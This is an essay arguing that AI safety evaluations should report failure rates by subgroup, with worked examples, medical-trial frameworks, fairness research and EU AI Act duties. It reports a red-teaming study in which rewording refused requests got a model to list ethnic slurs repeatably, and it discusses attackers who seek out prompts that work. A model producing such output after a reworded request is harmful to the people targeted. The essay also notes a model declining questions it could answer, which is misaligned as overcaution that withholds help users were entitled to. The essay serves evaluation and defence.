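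If a model fails on 2% of a benchmark's prompts and 5% of the prompts are in Spanish, its failure rate in Spanish could be anywhere from zero to 40%. A school choosing a tutor for Spanish-speaking pupils therefore needs the Spanish result. If half of the prompts were in Spanish, the rate could be no more than 4%, and a school willing to accept a 5% failure rate could decide from the average alone. These limits apply only to the prompts tested, so the evaluator still has to allow for chance when estimating the failure rate on other prompts.

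Even the group's failure rate may be the wrong figure for a single user. A company that sends a model the same prompt every morning needs to know that prompt's failure rate. Running the prompt many times is enough to estimate it, because the company uses only that prompt. About 300 responses without a failure would rule out a rate above 1%.

### The traffic mix is uncertain

If subgroup scores differ and the traffic mix is unknown or may change, the evaluator can compare each subgroup's failure rate with the highest rate the user would accept. If every rate is below that limit, no mix can raise the average above it. Otherwise, the decision may depend on the mix.

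Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of coding requests and 6% of legal requests, and a company accepts an average failure rate of up to 2%. With 10% legal requests the average is 1.05%, but it passes the limit once legal requests exceed about 27% of the traffic. If a new tenancy law pushed their share to 35%, the average would rise to 2.4%. The company could anticipate this by monitoring the share of legal requests, but only if it knew both failure rates and not just the original average.

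### Users can repeat or seek out weak prompts

A benchmark average is calculated as if requests arrive in fixed proportions, but someone looking for a harmful answer chooses the requests that work. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators state a threat model, which defines what counts as a successful attack, what harmful requests the attacker might make, and what resources and constraints the attacker has. An average based on one response per request describes an attacker who picks requests at random and tries each one once.

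A simple check is to rerun every prompt that failed. The chance that a prompt fails again, given that it failed the first time, is

repeat failure rate = (mean of p²) / m.

The repeat rate, the chance that a prompt that failed once will fail again, is 1% for model A, the same as its average failure rate, and 100% for model B. When the repeat rate is far above the average, a user who finds a failure can probably reproduce it, so the evaluator should report which kinds of prompt fail repeatedly.

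Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for slurs against Black people. When they changed the wording and asked about Asian Americans instead, it provided a list, and it did so again in all four reruns. The average failure rate over the two requests would be 50%, but the model doesn't seem to fail on either request at anything near that rate.

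### Failures differ in severity

When severity varies between prompts, the expected harm per request has two parts:

m × (mean severity) + (covariance of p and severity).

The average failure rate doesn't reflect the extra harm from a model that fails mainly on prompts where failures are serious.

People often disagree about how much worse one failure is than another, but an evaluator can work out how much their disagreement matters. Suppose a benchmark has 900 prompts where a failure would be minor, such as a rude reply, and 100 where it would be severe, such as dangerous medical advice.

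| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures, of 900 | 27 | 15 |
| Severe failures, of 100 | 1 | 6 |
| Average failure rate | 2.8% | 2.1% |

If a severe failure counts as much as w minor ones, the old version's total harm is 27 + w and the new version's is 15 + 6w, so the new version is worse whenever w is above 2.4. Nearly everyone would consider dangerous medical advice more than 2.4 times as bad as rudeness, so we can conclude that the new version is worse, despite its better average, without agreeing on an exact value of w.

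### A change may help some prompts and harm others

A developer that updates a model, its instructions or its safety filter should report results by subgroup as well as the net effect if the change could plausibly worsen performance on some prompts. Xu and Wu's comparison of OpenAI models showed that accuracy on some kinds of prompt can fall even when average accuracy rises. A business that relies on those prompts might want to delay the upgrade.

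The evaluator can check for such losses by collecting repeated responses and counting reliable gains and reliable losses separately. The evaluator can also use an interaction test to compare groups of prompts.

A change can seem to help the riskiest prompts most even when it has no effect. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts. An evaluator runs them all, labels the 100 or so that fail as high-risk, and reruns everything after an update that did nothing. Only about one of the high-risk prompts fails again, so their failure rate seems to fall from 100% to 1%, while the rate for the other prompts seems to rise from zero to 1%. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of responses to sort the prompts and another to measure their failure rates before the update.

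### When the average is enough

An average failure rate is all that a decision needs if three things are true: real requests match the tested mix, every failure does the same harm and these harms simply add up, and the decision depends only on the total. The expected harm from N requests is then

N × m × (harm per failure),

which contains nothing about how the failures are spread.

Suppose a company uses a model to fill in 200,000 invoices a month. The model gets 1.5% of them wrong, and each mistake costs £4 to correct. The company can expect to spend £12,000 a month on corrections, whether the mistakes are spread evenly or all involve the same type of invoice. If the company only wants to know whether the model is cheaper than its current clerks, it doesn't need a breakdown by invoice type.

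The breakdown matters if any of those assumptions fails. A customer who gets one wrong invoice may not mind, but one who gets twelve in a row may leave, so the total harm depends on how the errors are spread across customers as well as on how many there are. The company would also need a breakdown to reduce the errors instead of just paying for them, because it would have to know where they occur.

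### How medicine handles differing effects

Doctors have long faced a similar choice between a trial's average result and noisy results for subgroups. In PATH, a non-binding guideline, a panel of 16 experts encourages researchers to report results by patients' risk when a treatment works overall. The panel considered this breakdown most valuable when benefits and harms are closely balanced, when the treatment can do serious harm, and when patients' risks vary widely.

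Kent and colleagues illustrate the reason with an imaginary treatment that lowers the odds of a bad outcome by 25% but also causes that outcome in an extra 1% of patients. We can calculate its net effect at three levels of risk.

| Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points worse |
| 7% | 6.3% | 0.7 points better |
| 20% | 16.8% | 3.2 points better |

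A trial of patients with an average risk of 7% would show a benefit, but patients with a risk below about 4% would be better off untreated. A safety filter that blocks the same share of good answers on every topic could similarly have a net benefit on risky topics but do net harm on safe ones.

This pattern appeared in RITA-3, a trial of 1,810 patients with acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). The trial compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach and counted deaths and heart attacks over five years. Early invasive treatment greatly benefited the eighth of patients at highest risk but did not benefit the half at lowest risk.

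Sorting patients by overall risk works better than splitting them by one feature at a time. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, which applies PATH to a stroke trial, notes that risk factors often cluster in the same patients. Risk factors probably cluster in prompts too. A medical question in a language with little training text could be riskier than the average medical question or the average prompt in that language.

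PATH helps researchers decide whether a difference would matter, but they also need to know whether it is real. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, created a checklist called ICEMAN to help judge this. They note that 14% to 26% of trials and meta-analyses emphasize at least one difference between subgroups, and that many such claims later proved false.

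ICEMAN has five main questions for a single trial, and they are easy to apply to AI. Suppose an evaluator claims that an update made a model less safe in languages with little training text.

- Did the evaluator correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
- Does earlier evidence, such as tests of other models, support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
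- Did the evaluator test only a few possible differences, or allow for the number tested?
- Did the evaluator avoid an arbitrary cut-off for what counts as "little" training text?

The user then rates the claim's credibility from very low to high, where high means a probability of more than about 75% that the difference is real. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the p-value thresholds (0.05, 0.01 and 0.005) are arbitrary. A low p-value alone isn't enough for high credibility. ISIS-2's result for star signs, for example, would do badly on prior evidence and on the number of comparisons.

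Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited PATH and covered 162 trials. They found credible and clinically important differences in treatment effect in 24 of them. When researchers had sorted patients by overall risk, 87% of their claims were credible, compared with 32% when they had searched for individual features that changed the treatment's effect. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a single risk score automatically does well on some of ICEMAN's questions. Kent, who led the work on PATH, also worked on this review.

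The review also shows the danger of searching for subgroups after a trial finds no overall effect. Twelve reports did this, and 11 of them claimed to have found differences between patients. Selby and colleagues judged only three of those claims credible. PATH advises caution in such cases.

AI evaluators have less reason than medical researchers to stop at the overall average, because opposite effects on different prompts can average to zero and a second test usually takes little effort. An AI evaluator can often write 200 new prompts and repeat the comparison within days, whereas replications of subgroup findings in medicine are extremely rare.

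### From Gender Shades to model cards

The practice of reporting AI results by subgroup comes largely from research on fairness. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

| Error rate | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
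|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by gender or skin color alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. In two earlier benchmarks, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so an average over either would have given little weight to darker-skinned women, the group with the highest error rate.

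In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that new versions of the three systems made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women: about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon's system, which the first study hadn't covered, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group. These results suggest that publishing the breakdown prompted the improvements, although the companies may have had other reasons to update their systems.

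Anti-discrimination law is another reason to look at results by group. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) explains that indirect discrimination occurs when a practice seems neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at an unfair disadvantage. A good average is therefore no evidence that a system treats groups fairly.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a machine-learning model. A card describes the model's intended uses and limits and gives its results for different groups and combinations of groups. AI companies have since adopted the format and extended it to system cards, which cover a whole product, including its safeguards. According to Moshood and colleagues, large surveys have found that model cards vary substantially in content and completeness.

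### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires performance to be reported by group, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for such a system must include its performance for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, "when appropriate". Its technical documentation should cover its accuracy for those groups as well as its expected overall accuracy, according to the Commission's published list.

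These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A company can't measure accuracy by ethnicity or disability without knowing who belongs to each group, and European law restricts the use of such data. But the same amendments allow companies to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, provided other data wouldn't be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards.

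Article 13's rule on groups concerns groups of people rather than groups of prompts, so it doesn't clearly apply to a system that fails on questions about children's medicine doses regardless of who asks. But Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the system's accuracy, which seems to cover this kind of weakness.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties that already apply. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments didn't postpone them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must meet additional safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because the Act treats these models as posing systemic risks.

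A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it commit to analysing each systemic risk they identify and deciding whether it is acceptable (*Code of Practice*, unofficial edition by Zacherl, 2025), so an average over different risks wouldn't be enough. They also promise to send regulators a report on each model before releasing it.

Other parts of the code are relevant to users who search for weak prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an appendix that requires tests to match both a model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. As an example of current practice, the institute mentions pass@5 results on a test related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds,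 so it comes closer to what a persistent user could achieve than an average over single attempts does.

The code could also help outside evaluators choose subgroups. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that a company's report must describe the model's intended behaviour, including topics on which it should refuse. Evaluators could use those topics as subgroups, which would prevent them from choosing groups to fit the results.

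The Act and the code both apply when a business builds a high-risk product on a general-purpose model. A company that makes a hiring tool will have to document the tool's accuracy for different groups of applicants, but it may know little about the underlying model. Under the code, the model's developer must give the company the information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days of a request.

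### What laboratories publish

Recent system cards contain some breakdowns. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a forecast specifically for violations of its harassment policy. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 separates two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure would combine. According to the card, the model sometimes declines to answer questions it has enough information to answer, but doesn't give unfair or stereotyped answers.

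Moshood and colleagues tested how well outsiders can check developers' safety claims. They found 56 such claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, of which 29 could be tested by sending the model prompts. They took 97 harmful requests about self-harm, violence and discrimination from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. These were relevant to only 17 of the 29 claims, which shows that a benchmark can cover a broad topic without testing what a developer has claimed about it.

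Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers then created 1,836 variants by changing the requests in seven ways, and found counterexamples to six of the nine claims they could check by looking for refusals. Some of these counterexamples are open to dispute. For instance, the researchers count the list of slurs against the claim that Opus 4.8 avoids stereotyped outputs, although Anthropic's card made that claim about results on BBQ. But the study shows that a model can refuse more than 95% of requests in one set of wordings and still have repeatable failures on others.

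### Releasing results for every prompt

Even a detailed card can include only the breakdowns its writers thought of. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues recommended that researchers break down results by the features of a task that affect performance and publish the result for every item. Readers could then choose their own subgroups.

Academic projects have gone furthest in releasing the data behind their scores. Stanford's HELM project publishes its prompts and responses. With results for individual items, Stewart and colleagues could show that requests for copyrighted text behave differently from HarmBench's other requests, a difference that can't be seen in the average. Moshood and colleagues also released the data needed to reproduce their study. Developers' safety tests are harder to reanalyse because their cards generally give only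 summary rates and a few examples.

Item-level data don't have to include the prompts themselves, and each level of detail allows different checks.

| What the developer releases | What others can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and totals for each category | Apply their own weights | Can't look inside a category |
| Every result, with codes in place of prompts | Measure the spread of failures, and gains and losses between versions | Have to trust the grading and the category labels |
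| Every prompt and response | Regroup the prompts and check the grading | Could help attackers, and future models may train on the prompts |

The middle option seems underused. It reveals no harmful text, and if the developer included several responses to each prompt and kept the same codes for every version, it would be enough to calculate a repeat failure rate or to find out whether an update made the model fail prompts it used to pass.

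### Objections to subgroup reporting

Cost is a serious objection to reporting by subgroup, since every category needs enough prompts of its own. But an evaluator who already has the results for each prompt can publish the counts by category for almost nothing, with intervals that show how uncertain they are. Making each estimate precise is expensive, and is only worth paying for where the result could change a decision. If a category has no failures in 100 prompts and users would accept a failure rate of 5%, the evaluator can stop testing it and spend the money on a category closer to its limit.

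More categories also mean more false alarms, some by chance and some because automated judges flag cases wrongly. In Moshood and colleagues' study, automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused a request seemed to comply with a variant of it. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In the others, the variant no longer had the same harmful intent or the model hadn't really complied. A developer that published all 312 would have greatly exaggerated its models' failures. Evaluators can largely solve this by reading the flagged responses and retesting suspicious categories with new prompts.

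Developers could also abuse subgroup reporting by choosing the categories that make a model look best. This would be harder if they had to name the categories before testing and publish all the results, or if an outside body chose the categories. Releasing the result for every prompt would let critics try other groupings. Developers could still choose easy prompts, but that problem affects averages just as much.

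A harder objection is that a list of weak spots could help attackers. An attacker learns little from a 4% failure rate on chemistry questions, but a great deal from the exact wording of a request that always works. Developers can therefore publish failure rates by category and give the prompts only to regulators and trusted researchers. The European code already works somewhat like this. Regulators receive the full report on a model, and the public gets a summary where necessary.

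Software companies often keep a newly found flaw secret until they have fixed it, and AI developers could do the same with failing prompts. This works less well for a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, or for a model whose weights are public, since the developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. In those cases, warning users also informs attackers, and how much to disclose depends on how severe the harm would be.

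Publishing prompts can also spoil a benchmark, because future models may train on them and pass by remembering the answers. To avoid this, a developer can release results with codes in place of the prompts, keep part of the benchmark private, or publish prompts only after retiring them. Giving a few outside auditors access would let them check the grading without making the prompts public.

People who have to choose a model or approve a release often want one number, but their decision needn't depend on a plain average. A company could require an average failure rate below 1% and a rate below 5% in every category. It would need to retest any small category that failed, in case the result was due to chance. If it wants a single number, it could weight each category's failure rate by that category's share of the company's traffic and by the severity of a failure. It can do this only if the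 evaluator has published the subgroup rates.
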